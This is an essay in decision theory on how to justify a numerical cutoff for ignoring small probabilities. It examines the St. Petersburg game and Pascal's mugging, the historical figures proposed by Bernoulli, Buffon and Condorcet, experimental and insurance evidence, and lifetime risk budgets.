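# Justifying a Numerical Cutoff for Ignoring Small Probabilities

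## Why ignoring small probabilities requires a number

Probability discounting is a view in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose when outcomes are uncertain. It holds that one should, or at least may, treat a possibility as having probability zero if its probability is below a certain cutoff, whatever is at stake. This cutoff is also called the discounting threshold. Mathematicians and philosophers have proposed very different cutoffs since the eighteenth century. The French naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, while the contemporary philosopher Bradley Monton favours about 1 in 2 quadrillion (a quadrillion is 10^15).

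### Expected utility and its trouble with small chances

The standard theory of rational choice has no cutoff. It tells an agent to maximize expected utility, where utility is a measure of how good an outcome is. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, a doctoral thesis on the subject, gives the usual formula for an option X with possible outcomes o:

EU(X) = Σ p(o) × u(o)

The rule multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Kosonen's essay *Expected Value Fanaticism* illustrates it with charities. Charity A saves one person for certain. Charity B has a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people, which is 10 lives in expectation, so the rule favours B even though B will probably save nobody. The rule also favours a charity with a 0.1% chance of saving 10,000 people over A, and one with a 1 in 10^26 chance of saving 10^27 people, because each of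 these also saves 10 lives in expectation.

Many people accept the first step of this series and reject the last. Fanaticism is the view that one should accept every step. On this view, for any sure good and any probability above zero, some prize is large enough that a gamble with that probability of winning it is better than the sure good.

There are two main arguments for maximizing expected utility, and the first appeals to the long run. Over many gambles, the average gain will almost certainly be close to the expected utility per gamble, so maximizing expected utility will almost certainly do best overall. Kosonen objects that this depends on which gambles come up. If a prize is so improbable that the agent will almost certainly never win it, however often they try, then refusing such gambles will almost certainly do best. The second argument rests on a theorem of John von Neumann and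 Oskar Morgenstern, who showed that anyone whose preferences satisfy four conditions chooses as if maximizing expected utility. This argument is stronger because it does not need a long run, but it depends on accepting all four conditions in cases of tiny probability and enormous value. Two such cases have raised the most doubt about these conditions.

### The St. Petersburg game

A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If that takes n tosses, the prize is 2^n dollars, so it is $2 for heads on the first toss, $4 on the second and $8 on the third. The chance that the first heads comes on toss n is 1 in 2^n, so each possible length of the game adds $1 to the expected prize (1/2 × $2, then 1/4 × $4, then 1/8 × $8). Because the game has no maximum length, the expected prize grows without limit as these amounts are added. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg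 Paradox* notes that the theory therefore seems to make it rational to pay any finite fee to play once, although the player has a three-in-four chance of winning no more than $4. An older edition of the entry cites the philosopher Ian Hacking's estimate that few people would pay even $25.

The Swiss mathematicians Gabriel Cramer and Daniel Bernoulli gave the first replies, pointing out that an extra dollar is worth less to a rich person than to a poor one. If utility rises with the logarithm of the prize, the game is worth only about $4. This reply works for the original prizes, but the economist Karl Menger showed in 1934 that the organizer can always bring the problem back by raising the prizes fast enough to offset the declining value of extra money. The organizer could also offer prizes that may not lose value in this way, such as days of life.

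A more thorough solution is to put an upper bound on utility, which the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem requires. But a bound has odd consequences in ethics. Kosonen notes that for some very large number of people, saving them for certain would be better than saving any larger number with a probability just below one. Those who cannot accept this have a reason to change how they treat small probabilities instead.

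### Pascal's mugging

The second case, which needs no infinite series, comes from a 2009 dialogue by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who was developing an idea that Eliezer Yudkowsky and others had discussed informally. An unarmed stranger stops Pascal and asks for his money. The stranger claims to come from the Seventh Dimension and promises Pascal a thousand quadrillion happy days in return for ten livres.

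Pascal does not believe the stranger, but he cannot rule out that the offer is real. *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) continues the dialogue, and its Pascal puts the chance that the stranger could keep any promise he might make at no more than 1 in 10 quadrillion. At exactly that probability, Bostrom's offer is worth 100 happy days in expectation, which is a good return on ten livres. If Pascal's estimate does not fall as the promise grows, the stranger can always raise the expected value of his offer by promising more.

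Hiller and Hasan think the mugger's offer is a deeper problem than the St. Petersburg game. Whoever runs the game has to produce a coin and show that there is money in the bank, but the mugger doesn't have to show anything, since any chance above zero that he will pay is enough. Anyone could make such an offer at any moment. Hiller and Hasan respond without using a cutoff. They argue that for every reward that might follow from paying, there are other, equally improbable rewards that might follow from refusing. Others prefer to answer more directly that the chance that the mugger is honest is too small to count.

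### Nicolaus Bernoulli's proposal

That answer is as old as the problem. Nicolaus Bernoulli, a cousin of Daniel, posed the first version of the game in 1713, with a die in place of a coin. His reasoning survives in his letters, which Richard Pulskamp translated in *Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game* (2013). In February 1714, he wrote to the French mathematician Pierre Rémond de Montmort that the just value of a gamble is not always the average of its prizes weighted by their chances. Cases of very small probability, he wrote, "must be neglected and counted for nulls", even when the prize is very large. He argued that the same applies to ordinary lotteries with one or two great prizes and a very large number of tickets, where a ticket is worth less than its share of the prize money.

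In 1728 Cramer sent Nicolaus the coin version, with prizes of 1, 2, 4 and 8 coins (half the modern ones), and an explanation based on the value of money, which did not satisfy him. Nicolaus thought nobody of good sense would give 20 coins for the game because the player is morally certain to lose, and that the pleasure a fortune brings had little to do with it. "Morally certain" is an older expression for a probability so close to one that a reasonable person acts as if it were one.

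He saw at once that this explanation was incomplete. To price the game, one must know how small a probability has to be before it counts as null, and he called this "impossible to determine". He observed that there is no more reason to treat a probability of 1/100 as null than a probability of 1/99. Cramer agreed, replying that he could consult himself and say roughly how much wealth would content him, but could never fix the point at which a probability becomes zero.

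For the sake of the calculation, Nicolaus set a cutoff for ignoring small probabilities by working backwards from a man who refuses to pay 20 coins because he is sure of winning less. The next prize above 20 coins is 32, and the chance of winning 32 or more is 1/64 + 1/128 + 1/256 + …, or 1/32. The man therefore treats a probability of 1/32 as null, which leaves only the prizes of 1, 2, 4 and 8 coins and makes the game worth 2 coins. In a letter of 1732, Nicolaus kept the 16-coin prize, whose own probability is exactly 1/32, and the value rose to 2½ coins.

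The derivation cannot justify the cutoff, because it starts from the refusal that the cutoff is meant to explain. It also depends heavily on the man's supposed reason for refusing. With Cramer's prizes, each toss adds half a coin to the expected prize, so anyone who counts fewer than 40 tosses will value the game at less than 20 coins. A sensible person's refusal to pay 20 coins is therefore, by itself, compatible with any cutoff larger than 1 in 2^40, or about 1 in a trillion.

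### How discounting works

The simplest modern version of the proposal is Naive Discounting. For each option, the agent goes through the following steps:

1. List the possible outcomes with their probabilities.
2. Strike out every outcome whose own probability is below the cutoff.
3. Divide each remaining probability by their total, so that they again add up to one.
4. Calculate the expected utility from these new probabilities.

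The agent then chooses the option with the highest result. In the mugging, with a cutoff of 1 in 10,000, the second step removes the thousand quadrillion days. Paying then leads only to the certain loss of ten livres, so Pascal keeps his money. Nicolaus skipped the third step in his own calculations. Including it makes a visible difference only when the cutoff is high, as in his case, where it changes the result from 2 coins to about 2.13.

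Supporters disagree about whether ignoring small probabilities is required or only permitted. Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, argues that it is required, because people who maximize expected utility in cases like these will, with high probability, end up poor or close to death for no good reason. On this view, which Monton calls Nicolausian discounting, very small probabilities should be treated as zero regardless of the utilities involved. Nicholas J. J. Smith (2014) claims only that it is permitted. Smith argues that decision theory already requires us to ignore outcomes of probability zero, and that no practical rule can demand infinite precision. So for any given lottery, there must be some margin above zero within which ignoring an outcome still counts as following the rule.

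A permission to ignore small probabilities is easier to defend than a requirement, but it rules out less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that under Smith's principle somebody could still pay a fortune to play the St. Petersburg game without being irrational. The argument from precision also doesn't specify how wide the margin is. Smith allows it to vary from one lottery to the next, so no single figure has to apply to every lottery, but the agent still needs a figure for each one.

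### The proposed figures

| Who | When | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nicolaus Bernoulli | 1728 | 1 in 32, for one imagined player |
| Buffon | 1777 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Condorcet | late 18th century | 1 in 144,768 |
| Smith | 2014 | some probability above zero, which can differ between lotteries |
| Monton | 2019 | about 1 in 2 quadrillion |

The French mathematician Émile Borel, who tied his figures to physical scale, placed some of them lower still.

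The value of the St. Petersburg game depends surprisingly little on which of the last three numerical cutoffs one picks. At 1 in 10,000, the last toss that counts is the thirteenth, because the first heads has a 1 in 8,192 chance of coming on that toss and only a 1 in 16,384 chance of coming on the fourteenth. Each toss that counts adds $1, so the game is worth $13, and the rescaling in the third step adds less than a cent. At Condorcet's 1 in 144,768, the last toss that counts is the seventeenth (1 in 131,072), so the game is worth $17. Monton's cutoff lies between 1 in 2^50 and 1 in 2^51, so fifty tosses count and the game is worth $50.

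So a cutoff 200 billion times smaller than Buffon's adds $37 to the price, because each halving of the cutoff brings in one more toss, worth a dollar. Still, the resulting $50 is twice what Hacking thought people would pay. With Cramer's smaller prizes, Monton's cutoff gives 25 coins, more than the 20 that Nicolaus thought no sensible person would offer. A defender of Monton's cutoff can attribute these differences to the declining value of extra money, but then the game by itself gives little guidance on where the cutoff should lie.

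Things are very different when a choice depends on a single improbable event. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* describes a donor who can fund either an anti-malaria charity that will certainly save a thousand happy lives or speculative research on a mythical substance, which has a 1 in 10^18 chance of producing 10^27 happy lives. The research is worth a billion lives in expectation, but its chance of success is below all three cutoffs, so the donor gives to the malaria charity.

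Suppose that the research is a thousand times more likely to succeed, at 1 in a quadrillion. It is still worth nothing under Buffon's cutoff or Condorcet's, but under Monton's it is worth a trillion lives, far more than the malaria charity. In the coin game, the value is spread evenly over the tosses, so ignoring one toss lowers the game's value by a dollar. Here, all the value comes from a single outcome, so the choice of charity reverses when that outcome's probability crosses the cutoff. A rule to ignore "very small" probabilities therefore doesn't determine which charity to support unless it gives a number.

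### What a justification has to achieve

A good argument for a particular cutoff would first have to show that it excludes the gambles people object to, which is hard to do. Kosonen retells a case in which the devil visits somebody with one year left to live. He offers ten happy years with probability 0.999, and otherwise immediate death. He then offers to trade this for a hundred years with probability 0.999 × 0.999, and each further trade multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After some 50,000 trades, the chance of survival is below 1 in 10^21.

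A cutoff stops this process, but late. Someone who values each year equally and uses Monton's figure will accept about 35,200 trades before the chance of the prize is small enough to ignore. With Buffon's figure the number is about 9,200, by which point the chance of living is barely above 1 in 10,000. Most people would call both bargains mad. Kosonen, crediting Beckstead and Thomas's *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, concludes that no cutoff rules out all the objectionable choices and only those, since a gamble just above the line is hardly better than one just below it.

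Raising the cutoff would rule out precautions that sensible people take, because the cutoff also applies to dangers. With a cutoff of 1 in 10,000, a 1 in 20,000 risk of death and a 1 in 20 million risk both count as zero, so there is no reason to spend even a small sum to reduce the first to the second. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, discusses this kind of indifference as "probability insensitivity". Small risks to many people raise a related worry. In an example of Kosonen's, someone fires into the air at a crowded celebration. The bullet has a negligible chance of injuring any given person but will very probably injure somebody. If each person's risk is treated as zero, the shot counts as good for everyone, because each person enjoys a moment of excitement.

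A cutoff has to be high enough that we refuse the devil and low enough that we still take the precautions, and it is not obvious that any figure meets both conditions. Even if a range of figures did, Nicolaus's question about 1/99 and 1/100 would remain. With a cutoff of 1 in 10,000, a 1 in 9,999 chance of saving a hundred million people is worth about ten thousand lives, while a 1 in 10,001 chance of saving the same people is worth nothing. Anyone who proposes a cutoff therefore needs a reason for choosing that figure over one slightly higher or lower. Buffon and Condorcet tried to justify their cutoffs by the risk of dying on an ordinary day.

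## Cutoffs taken from the everyday risks of death that people ignore

Buffon set out his argument in a 1777 essay, which Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca translated in *Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon's 'Essays on Moral Arithmetic'* (2010). He wanted to know how probable something has to be before we may treat it as morally certain. He placed moral certainty between doubt and what he called physical certainty, such as our confidence that the sun will rise tomorrow. He calculated physical certainty by supposing that people had watched the sun rise for 6,000 years and doubling the odds for each day, which gave odds of 2^2,189,999 to 1. He had no such record for moral certainty, so he looked for a probability that people already ignore, and chose the risk of sudden death.

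### Buffon's argument from the mortality table

The argument runs as follows:

1. Of everything that depends on chance, death is what people fear most. A probability too small to make somebody fear death is therefore too small to justify any other fear.
2. Hope differs from fear only as positive differs from negative, so the same measure applies to hopes.
3. A man in good health does not fear that he will die within the next 24 hours.
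4. According to the mortality tables, the odds that a man of 56 will live through the day are 10,189 to 1.
5. At 56 a man's reason is mature and his experience long, so his lack of fear does not come from ignorance.
6. Any fear or hope with a probability of about 1 in 10,000 or less should therefore count for nothing.

Buffon applied this to all games, bets, perils and risks. Where the probability is below 1 in 10,000, he wrote, "it must be, and it is in fact for us, absolutely zero". His example was a lottery with one prize and ten thousand blanks. In his view, someone with a single ticket has no more reason to hope for the prize than to fear dying that day, and since death matters more to him than the prize, he should think about the prize even less. If he buys a new ticket every day, Buffon would bet him at even odds that he will die before he wins.

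Buffon used a second, much higher cutoff when only money was at stake. Neugebauer notes in *Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox* (2010), a survey of the game's history with new experiments, that Buffon thought the fear of death so much stronger than other feelings that a cutoff of 1 in 1,000 was enough for judging the value of a sum of money.

Daniel Bernoulli had heard of the idea long before Buffon published it, and in March 1762 he wrote to Buffon approving of the method but disagreeing with the number. The mortality table counts everyone who dies, including people who were already ill that morning and had reason to be afraid. Healthy people, who feel no fear, face a smaller risk, so Bernoulli thought the principle led to a cutoff of 1 in 100,000. Buffon printed the letter in a note and conceded that the odds for a strong and healthy man might be a little better than 10,000 to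 1, but he saw hardly any need to go as far as 100,000. He added that the difference did not affect his main conclusions.

He was right about the St. Petersburg game, where Bernoulli's figure adds only $3 to the price. But a patient facing a 1 in 50,000 risk of dying in an operation would ignore it under Buffon's cutoff and count it in full under Bernoulli's.

Buffon also answered two objections that he raised himself, and his answers damage his argument more than the objections do. He admitted that people do prepare for sudden death. For example, someone who accepts a large deposit from a friend writes a note about it the same day. Buffon replied that this person writes the note out of honesty, to put the owner's mind at rest, and not because he fears dying. But the note can reassure the owner only if the holder's sudden death is worth guarding against, and Buffon wants to count the probability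 of that death as zero.

The other objection was that hope seems to arise at lower probabilities than fear, so one measure cannot apply to both. Buffon replied that he was measuring the reasons for these feelings, not the feelings themselves, and that a wise man judges his hopes and fears only by their probability. This reply defends using one measure for both, but it undermines his evidence for the cutoff, which was only that a man of 56 does not feel afraid. If feelings are a poor measure of reasons, the man may have reason to be afraid even though he isn't.

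### Condorcet's use of a difference

No court can be completely sure that a defendant is guilty, so Condorcet, who published a treatise on the reliability of majority decisions in 1785, wanted a figure for how small the risk of convicting an innocent person must be for a citizen to reasonably accept it. Nicolaus Bernoulli's uncle Jakob had raised the same problem at the start of the century. In a passage that Neugebauer quotes, Jakob wanted the magistrates to decide whether 99/100 of certainty is enough or whether 999/1,000 is necessary. Condorcet instead looked for a risk that people already accept in their own lives.

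His figure, 1 in 144,768, is the difference between the chance that a 47-year-old will die within a week and the chance that a 37-year-old will. He worked with yearly chances of 1 in 480 and 1 in 580 and divided each by the 52 weeks of the year:

1/(52 × 480) − 1/(52 × 580) = 1/144,768.

People aged 47 do not feel less safe than they did at 37, so they evidently do not notice an increase in risk of this size.

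Buffon's figure covers a man's whole risk of dying, which he may accept only because he has no choice. Subtracting one age's risk from another's is a good alternative because it removes the part everybody has to bear and leaves an increase that nobody seems to mind. The difference also suits the courts better, because the chance of a wrongful conviction adds to the other dangers in a citizen's life.

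A person can accept a risk without treating it as zero. A citizen can accept a 1 in 144,768 chance of wrongful conviction in order to have courts at all, and still prefer a procedure that halves the chance with no added drawbacks. Someone who counted the risk as zero would be indifferent between the two procedures. Neugebauer names Condorcet among those who objected to treating small probabilities as zero, so it is doubtful that Condorcet would have wanted his figure to serve as a cutoff in the modern sense.

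The derivation also has a weakness that Buffon's lacks, because its result depends on the gap between the two ages. If Condorcet had compared people of 37 and 38, the difference would have been about a tenth as large, or very roughly 1 in 1.4 million, and people of 38 don't feel less safe than people of 37 either. A twenty-year gap would have given a larger figure. An increase that nobody notices also isn't necessarily negligible, since someone who notices no change from one birthday to the next will still notice the change from 37 to 87.

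### Gibbon's lottery

Edward Gibbon, the historian of the Roman Empire, objected to Buffon's argument in a note to his memoirs. He agreed that people do not worry about dying within the day, but he attributed this to a lack of thought. He asked whether his readers would feel perfectly at ease if a public lottery were held to choose somebody for immediate death and their own name were on one of the ten thousand tickets.

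Gibbon's lottery has the same outcome as Buffon's example and almost the same probability. The main difference is that the person now clearly sees the danger. If 1 in 10,000 is too small to matter, we should be as calm about the ticket as we are about an ordinary day, but hardly anybody would be.

Buffon could reply that the unease is mistaken. A lottery that chooses a victim is vivid and cruel, and people tend to fear such things more than their probability warrants. The man of 56 already runs a risk of this size every day, and the ticket only doubles it for one day. If he was right to be calm about the everyday risk, it is not obvious why he should be alarmed by the added one.

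This reply is fair, because unease is no better evidence than calm. But it leaves Buffon with two opposite reactions to the same probability and no way to tell which is correct, and his derivation requires the calm one to be correct. If the organizers let the man pay a small coin to withdraw his name, he would surely do so. This hardly seems foolish, yet Buffon's cutoff gives him no reason to pay. American regulators, who value preventing one expected death at about ten million dollars or more, would consider even a thousand dollars a reasonable price for withdrawing.

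### Why a day, and why a man of 56?

Buffon's figure depends heavily on his choice of a day as the unit of time. A risk of 1 in 10,000 a day, if it stays level for a year, comes to

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^365 ≈ 0.036,

or about 3.6%. A man of 56 who ran this risk would be sensible to make a will and to think about how his family would live without him. So if Buffon had asked whether people ignore the chance of dying within the year, the answer would often have been no.

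A shorter period gives a smaller probability. The man does not fear that he will die within the next hour, and by Buffon's table his chance of doing so is about 1 in 245,000. Bernoulli's 1 in 100,000 is his chance of dying within about two and a half hours, and Monton's 1 in 2 quadrillion is his chance of dying within about half a microsecond. He is equally calm about all these periods, so his calm doesn't justify choosing one over another, and a day is only a convenient choice.

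The lottery example has the same difficulty. Buffon's bet with the daily player looks roughly fair at first, because the player's chance of winning on any day is nearly the same as his chance of dying. So his chance of winning before he dies is substantial, though a little less than even because his risk of death rises as he gets older. Buffon meant the bet to cure the player of his hope of winning, but the player has some reason to hope, since he has a 42% chance of winning at least once if he lives for another fifteen years and buys a ticket every day.

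The cutoff also depends on which man is chosen. If people are right to ignore a risk of 1 in 10,190, the cutoff is at least that high, but it could be higher. A vigorous man of 70 has a greater risk and still doesn't spend the morning worrying that he will die by nightfall, so the same argument would give a higher cutoff if it started with him, and a lower one if it started with a man of 25. Buffon chose 56 because he thought judgment was at its best at that age. That is a reason to trust the man's attitude to risks in general, but not a reason to use the size of his own risk as the cutoff.

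Medicine has also greatly reduced this risk. Recent official life tables for Britain and the United States give a man of 56 a chance of very roughly 0.5% to 1% of dying within the year. Dividing by 365 gives a daily chance of about 1 in 73,000 to 1 in 37,000, some four to seven times smaller than in Buffon's table. A man who faces the daily risk in Buffon's table today is probably in his mid-seventies.

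A defender could say that the cutoff should change with the mortality tables. A 1 in 20,000 chance of a large prize would then have been worth nothing in 1777 but would be worth something now, because antibiotics and blood-pressure pills have helped people live longer. It is hard to see why longer lives should change which lottery tickets are worth buying.

### Risks that nobody can do much about

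There is a simpler explanation of why the man of 56 gives no thought to dying today, which is that there is very little he can do about it. Suppose that he is choosing between two ways of spending the day, A and B, and that he has the same probability p of dying suddenly in either case. The expected utility of A is then

(1 − p) × u(A) + p × u(death),

and the expected utility of B is the same with u(B) in place of u(A). The last term is identical in both, so he should choose A whenever u(A) is greater than u(B), whatever the size of p, as long as it is below one. He can ignore the risk without treating it as zero. He could ignore it if it were 1 in 10 as well, provided that it really was the same whichever option he chose and that death cost him the same in each.

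An agent with no cutoff would therefore behave as Buffon's man does. To find out whether people ignore a risk because it is small, we have to look at cases where they could reduce it with some effort. The friend's deposit is one such case. Writing a note takes a minute and removes most of the harm that a sudden death would do, and people write the note. Fastening a seatbelt is another example.

People regard a risk differently when they have to choose it, as a dispute from Buffon's time shows. Inoculation gave a person a mild form of smallpox to protect against the severe form, and it killed a small fraction of those inoculated. As Sheynin recounts in *Probability and Statistics in the 18th Century* (2002), Daniel Bernoulli calculated that inoculation would lengthen the average life by two years and recommended it. The mathematician Jean le Rond d'Alembert objected that not everybody would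 accept a low risk of immediate death in exchange for two more years in the distant future. The risk of dying from inoculation was far higher than 1 in 10,000, so the dispute does not contradict Buffon's figure. But the people d'Alembert had in mind lived calmly with the risk of catching smallpox and hesitated over a smaller risk they would have to bring on themselves.

Condorcet's method deals with only part of this problem. It subtracts the risk that everybody has to bear, but a man of 47 has no more control over the increase in his risk since age 37 than over the rest.

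### What people ignore in experiments

Experiments can test whether people will pay for small chances of winning a prize. Neugebauer did this with versions of the St. Petersburg game that had a capped prize. The smallest prize was one euro, and each further successful draw doubled it up to the cap. Raising the cap adds larger and less probable prizes, so if people ignore chances below some level, their offers should stop rising once the probabilities of the added prizes fall below that level.

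He first ran the game with 137 economics students in Hannover, who bid with their own money. The highest bidder got to play and paid the second-highest bid, so in theory everyone had a reason to bid what the game was worth to them. Some groups had a limit of €250, €1,000 or €10,000, and one had no stated limit. The median bids were all between €1.50 and about €2, although the average prize rises from about €5 with the €250 limit to over €7 with the €10,000 limit.

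To find the point at which offers stop rising, Neugebauer and two student researchers then asked 361 people, most of them students in a university canteen, for the most they would pay. These are the results, together with the average prize in each version:

| Largest prize | Average prize | Median offer | Mean offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| €10 | €2.63 | €1 | €1.39 |
| €16 | €3.00 | €2 | €2.58 |
| €32 | €3.50 | €3 | €3.56 |
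| €50 | €3.78 | €3 | €3.17 |
| €100 | €4.28 | €3 | €4.82 |
| €1,000 | €5.98 | €3 | €5.91 |

The median offer rises until the largest prize is €32, which has a 1 in 32 chance, and then stays at €3. A third experiment, another auction with 232 students in Granada, gave a similar pattern. Offers were lower with a limit of €16 than with most higher limits, and Neugebauer found no significant differences above €32. He concludes that people bid as if probabilities below 1/32 were zero, the level Nicolaus Bernoulli had picked for his imagined player.

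The evidence is weaker than this agreement suggests. Raising the limit from €32 to €50 adds only 28 cents to the average prize, which is hard to detect with about fifty people in each group who name mostly round sums. In the canteen survey the mean offer dips at €50 but then rises again, and at the highest limit it almost equals the average prize. This is partly due to a few very large offers that were not serious. The people who named €50 or €100 turned the game down when the researchers offered it for €5. Neugebauer tries to rule out a missed effect by calculating that the combined power of his tests, their chance of detecting a small difference if one exists, is at least 98.6%. The true figure is probably lower, because he multiplies error rates as if the tests were independent, although they share a comparison group.

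Risk aversion could also explain the low bids. Neugebauer describes an experiment by James Cox and colleagues, who offered thirty people games of one to nine tosses for 25 cents less than the average prize. Most of them refused to play, which the researchers attributed to risk aversion. The same aversion would hold down bids in Neugebauer's games, whether or not the bidders ignored the rarest prizes.

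Insurance experiments come closer to Buffon's subject because they involve losses. In 1977, Paul Slovic and colleagues reported on laboratory games in which players could insure against losses that had different probabilities but the same expected value. Players bought more insurance against likely small losses than against unlikely large ones. A risk-averse person who maximizes expected utility would do the reverse, because insurance is most useful against ruinous losses. Slovic and colleagues suggested that people do not worry about a hazard until its probability passes some threshold.

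Later work makes it doubtful that people share one threshold. In a 1993 experiment by Gary McClelland, William Schulze and Don Coursey, people bid for insurance against unlikely losses. Some bid nothing or almost nothing, while others bid well above the expected loss, so the average bid would represent almost none of them.

Researchers on flood insurance call this threshold the "threshold level of concern", the probability below which a person ignores a hazard. Peter Robinson and Wouter Botzen studied it in online experiments with Dutch homeowners. *Valuing Insurance Against Small Probability Risks* (Mankai, Marchand and Le, 2024) reports that the homeowners inclined to buy flood insurance at all would pay considerably more than their expected loss. This again looks like a split between people who disregard the risk and people who value it at more than the expected loss. A threshold that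 varies so much from person to person is not a common cutoff.

Mankai and colleagues pooled 65 estimates from 38 studies of insurance against material losses with a probability of 5% or less. On average, people were willing to pay 87% of the expected loss, but the average was 64% in surveys and 146% in experiments. The distribution of estimates has two peaks, with about 71% of estimates below the expected loss and 14% above twice the expected loss. McClelland and colleagues found that individuals split into two groups, but these peaks are not evidence of such a split, because each estimate is an average across a study's participants.

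Mankai and colleagues found that people offered less for insurance in studies that did not state the probability of a loss than in studies that did. When the probability was stated, people offered more relative to the expected loss if the probability was lower, which Mankai and colleagues note seems to contradict the idea that people neglect small probabilities. They suggest that people who have to judge a risk from experience have usually seen few losses or none, and so underestimate it. If so, much apparent neglect comes from people underestimating the risk rather than knowing its size and treating it as zero.

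Insurance coverage rates are weak evidence of which risks people ignore. According to a Congressional Budget Office report cited in *InsurAgent* (2025), a paper on simulating decisions to buy flood insurance, the national flood programme covers only 18% of properties in the highest-risk zones of the United States, and 4% elsewhere. A property in the highest-risk zones has at least a 1% chance of flooding each year. If going without insurance meant ignoring the risk, most owners there would have a cutoff above 1% a year. But some can't afford the premium, and others may expect the government to help them after a disaster.

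### From what people ignore to what they should ignore

Buffon wrote that a small probability must be zero for us and that it is in fact zero for us, as though these were the same claim. The experiments give us good reason to distinguish them. If ordinary behaviour did set the cutoff, the best direct measurement would be Neugebauer's 1 in 32, over 300 times higher than Buffon's figure. Someone who applied it to dangers would ignore a 3% chance of dying in an operation. No supporter of probability discounting recommends this, so they must already think that people sometimes ignore probabilities they ought to take into account. They therefore need a separate reason for thinking that the man of 56 is not making the same mistake.

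The most promising reason is that attention is costly. Mankai and colleagues mention the effort of finding out about premiums, coverage and the probability of a loss as one explanation of low demand for insurance. If it costs c to look into a danger, and doing so would prevent a loss of size L that has probability p, the effort is worthwhile only if

p × L > c.

Suppose looking into a danger takes a dollar's worth of time. Then one should ignore a possible $10,000 loss if its probability is below 1 in 10,000, which is Buffon's figure. This seems a sensible explanation of why busy people disregard most of the unlikely things that might happen to them.

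This explanation of why it is reasonable to ignore everyday risks is itself an application of expected utility, and it doesn't justify a fixed cutoff. The probability below which the effort isn't worthwhile is c/L, so it falls as the possible loss grows. It is 1 in 10 million for a loss worth $10 million, which is roughly how American regulators value a life, and it would be far smaller for the mugger's thousand quadrillion happy days. A cutoff in the sense of probability discounting has to stay the same whatever is at stake.

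### One in a million

Unlike Buffon, many people who work on risk now assume as a rule of thumb that a 1 in a million chance of death is large enough to act on. They call this chance a micromort, a unit that makes small dangers easier to compare. If a life is valued at $10 million, a person should be willing to pay about $10 to avoid one micromort, so a precaution that costs less than that is worth taking.

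The chance that a passenger will die on a commercial flight is now around 1 in 10 million. Suppose an airline skipped some inspections and the chance rose to 1 in a million. Most passengers who knew this would pay a few dollars more to fly with a competitor, and few people would think them irrational. Under Buffon's cutoff, or Condorcet's, both risks count as zero, so the cheaper ticket is better.

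Lightning is a more familiar case. In any year, a person's chance of being struck is less than 1 in a million, and almost nine in ten victims survive, so the chance of being killed is lower than 1 in 10 million. People still get out of the water when they hear thunder, which shows that a hazard can be very rare over a year and still be worth a simple precaution at the right moment. The example does not prove that people act on a risk of 1 in 10 million, because a swimmer in a storm is in more danger than the yearly average suggests.

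Others have treated the same number as negligible. Borel called a probability below 1 in a million impossible on the human scale, and Neugebauer mentions writings on trivial risks that give both 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million as levels people commonly ignore. The two uses conflict less than they seem to, because a person may reasonably ignore a danger of 1 in a million when there is no easy way to avoid it, yet fasten a strap against the same danger when the strap is already in his hand. But a person who treats the probability as zero has no reason to fasten the strap.

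If these small precautions are reasonable, a cutoff for single risks has to be below 1 in a million, which rules out the figures of Buffon, Bernoulli and Condorcet. We can't infer how far below, since Monton's figure is compatible with all of the examples. The case against the higher figures is also incomplete, because a supporter of Buffon could reply that 1 in a million is negligible on a single occasion, and that we take the precaution because the occasions add up. An airline carries millions of passengers, and one person may take hundreds of flights.

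## Cutoffs taken from the number of decisions in a lifetime

As with the airline, the occasions add up for someone who ignores the danger every time. The philosopher Yoaav Isaacs argued in *Probabilities Cannot Be Rationally Neglected* (2016) that neglecting a small risk in each of many decisions can make disaster nearly certain. He was objecting to Smith's claim in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?* (2014) that it is permissible to ignore small probabilities.

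Suppose that a man saves a few seconds by crossing a busy road without looking, and that each crossing has a 1 in 20,000 chance of killing him. With Buffon's cutoff of 1 in 10,000, the danger counts as zero, so he has a reason to save the seconds and no reason to look. If he crosses four times a day for fifty years and reasons the same way each time, his chance of dying on the road is

1 − (1 − 1/20,000)^73,050 ≈ 0.97.

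For any cutoff above zero, enough decisions with a risk just below it will make disaster nearly certain. Lowering the cutoff increases the number of decisions needed, which may then be more than anyone could ever make. At Monton's cutoff of 1 in 2 quadrillion, about 9 × 10^15 decisions would bring the chance of disaster to 99%.

### Judging similar choices together

Smith replied in 2016, and Monton later gave much the same answer. According to Kosonen, their view is that a person should evaluate relevantly similar choices together, and should not ignore an event if its total probability across those choices is above the cutoff. The man at the roadside then has to choose a policy for all fifty years. Never looking in that time has a 97% chance of killing him, so he should not ignore the risk.

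Kosonen notes that this reply assumes that rational people can commit to their future choices. Suppose the man knows that he will cross carelessly tomorrow whatever he does today. Today's crossing adds at most 1 in 20,000 to his risk of death, so he ignores that risk again. Someone who maximizes expected utility doesn't need to commit, because a 1 in 20,000 chance of death outweighs saving a few seconds at each crossing.

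It is also unclear whether past choices belong to the group. Suppose the road is quieter, with a 1 in a million chance of death per crossing, and the man is old and has only fifty crossings left. Together they carry a risk of 1 in 20,000, which is below Buffon's cutoff. If only future crossings count, he can now stop looking. If past crossings also count, he has to keep looking, but dangers he has already survived are a strange reason to take care.

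### From a budget to a cutoff

Kosonen also discusses groups of people who each ignore a small chance. They could instead choose a cutoff low enough to avoid the problem, Kosonen mentions, and lower it further if the problem still arises. Kosonen leaves the details open. The arithmetic below extends the idea to one person's lifetime and is not Kosonen's.

1. A person makes N decisions and in each of them ignores one event, whose probability is at most t.
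2. The chance that at least one of the ignored events happens is no greater than the sum of their probabilities, which is at most N × t.
3. The person settles on b, the greatest chance they will accept that an ignored event ever happens. This is their ignored-risk budget.
4. They stay within the budget as long as N × t is no greater than b, so the highest cutoff they can use is

t = b/N.

The second step holds even if the events are not independent. If two of them can happen together, adding their probabilities counts the overlap twice, so the sum can only be too high. Statisticians use the same division, called the Bonferroni correction, when they run many tests at once. A researcher who runs 20 tests and wants at most a 5% chance of any false alarm allows each test a 0.25% chance.

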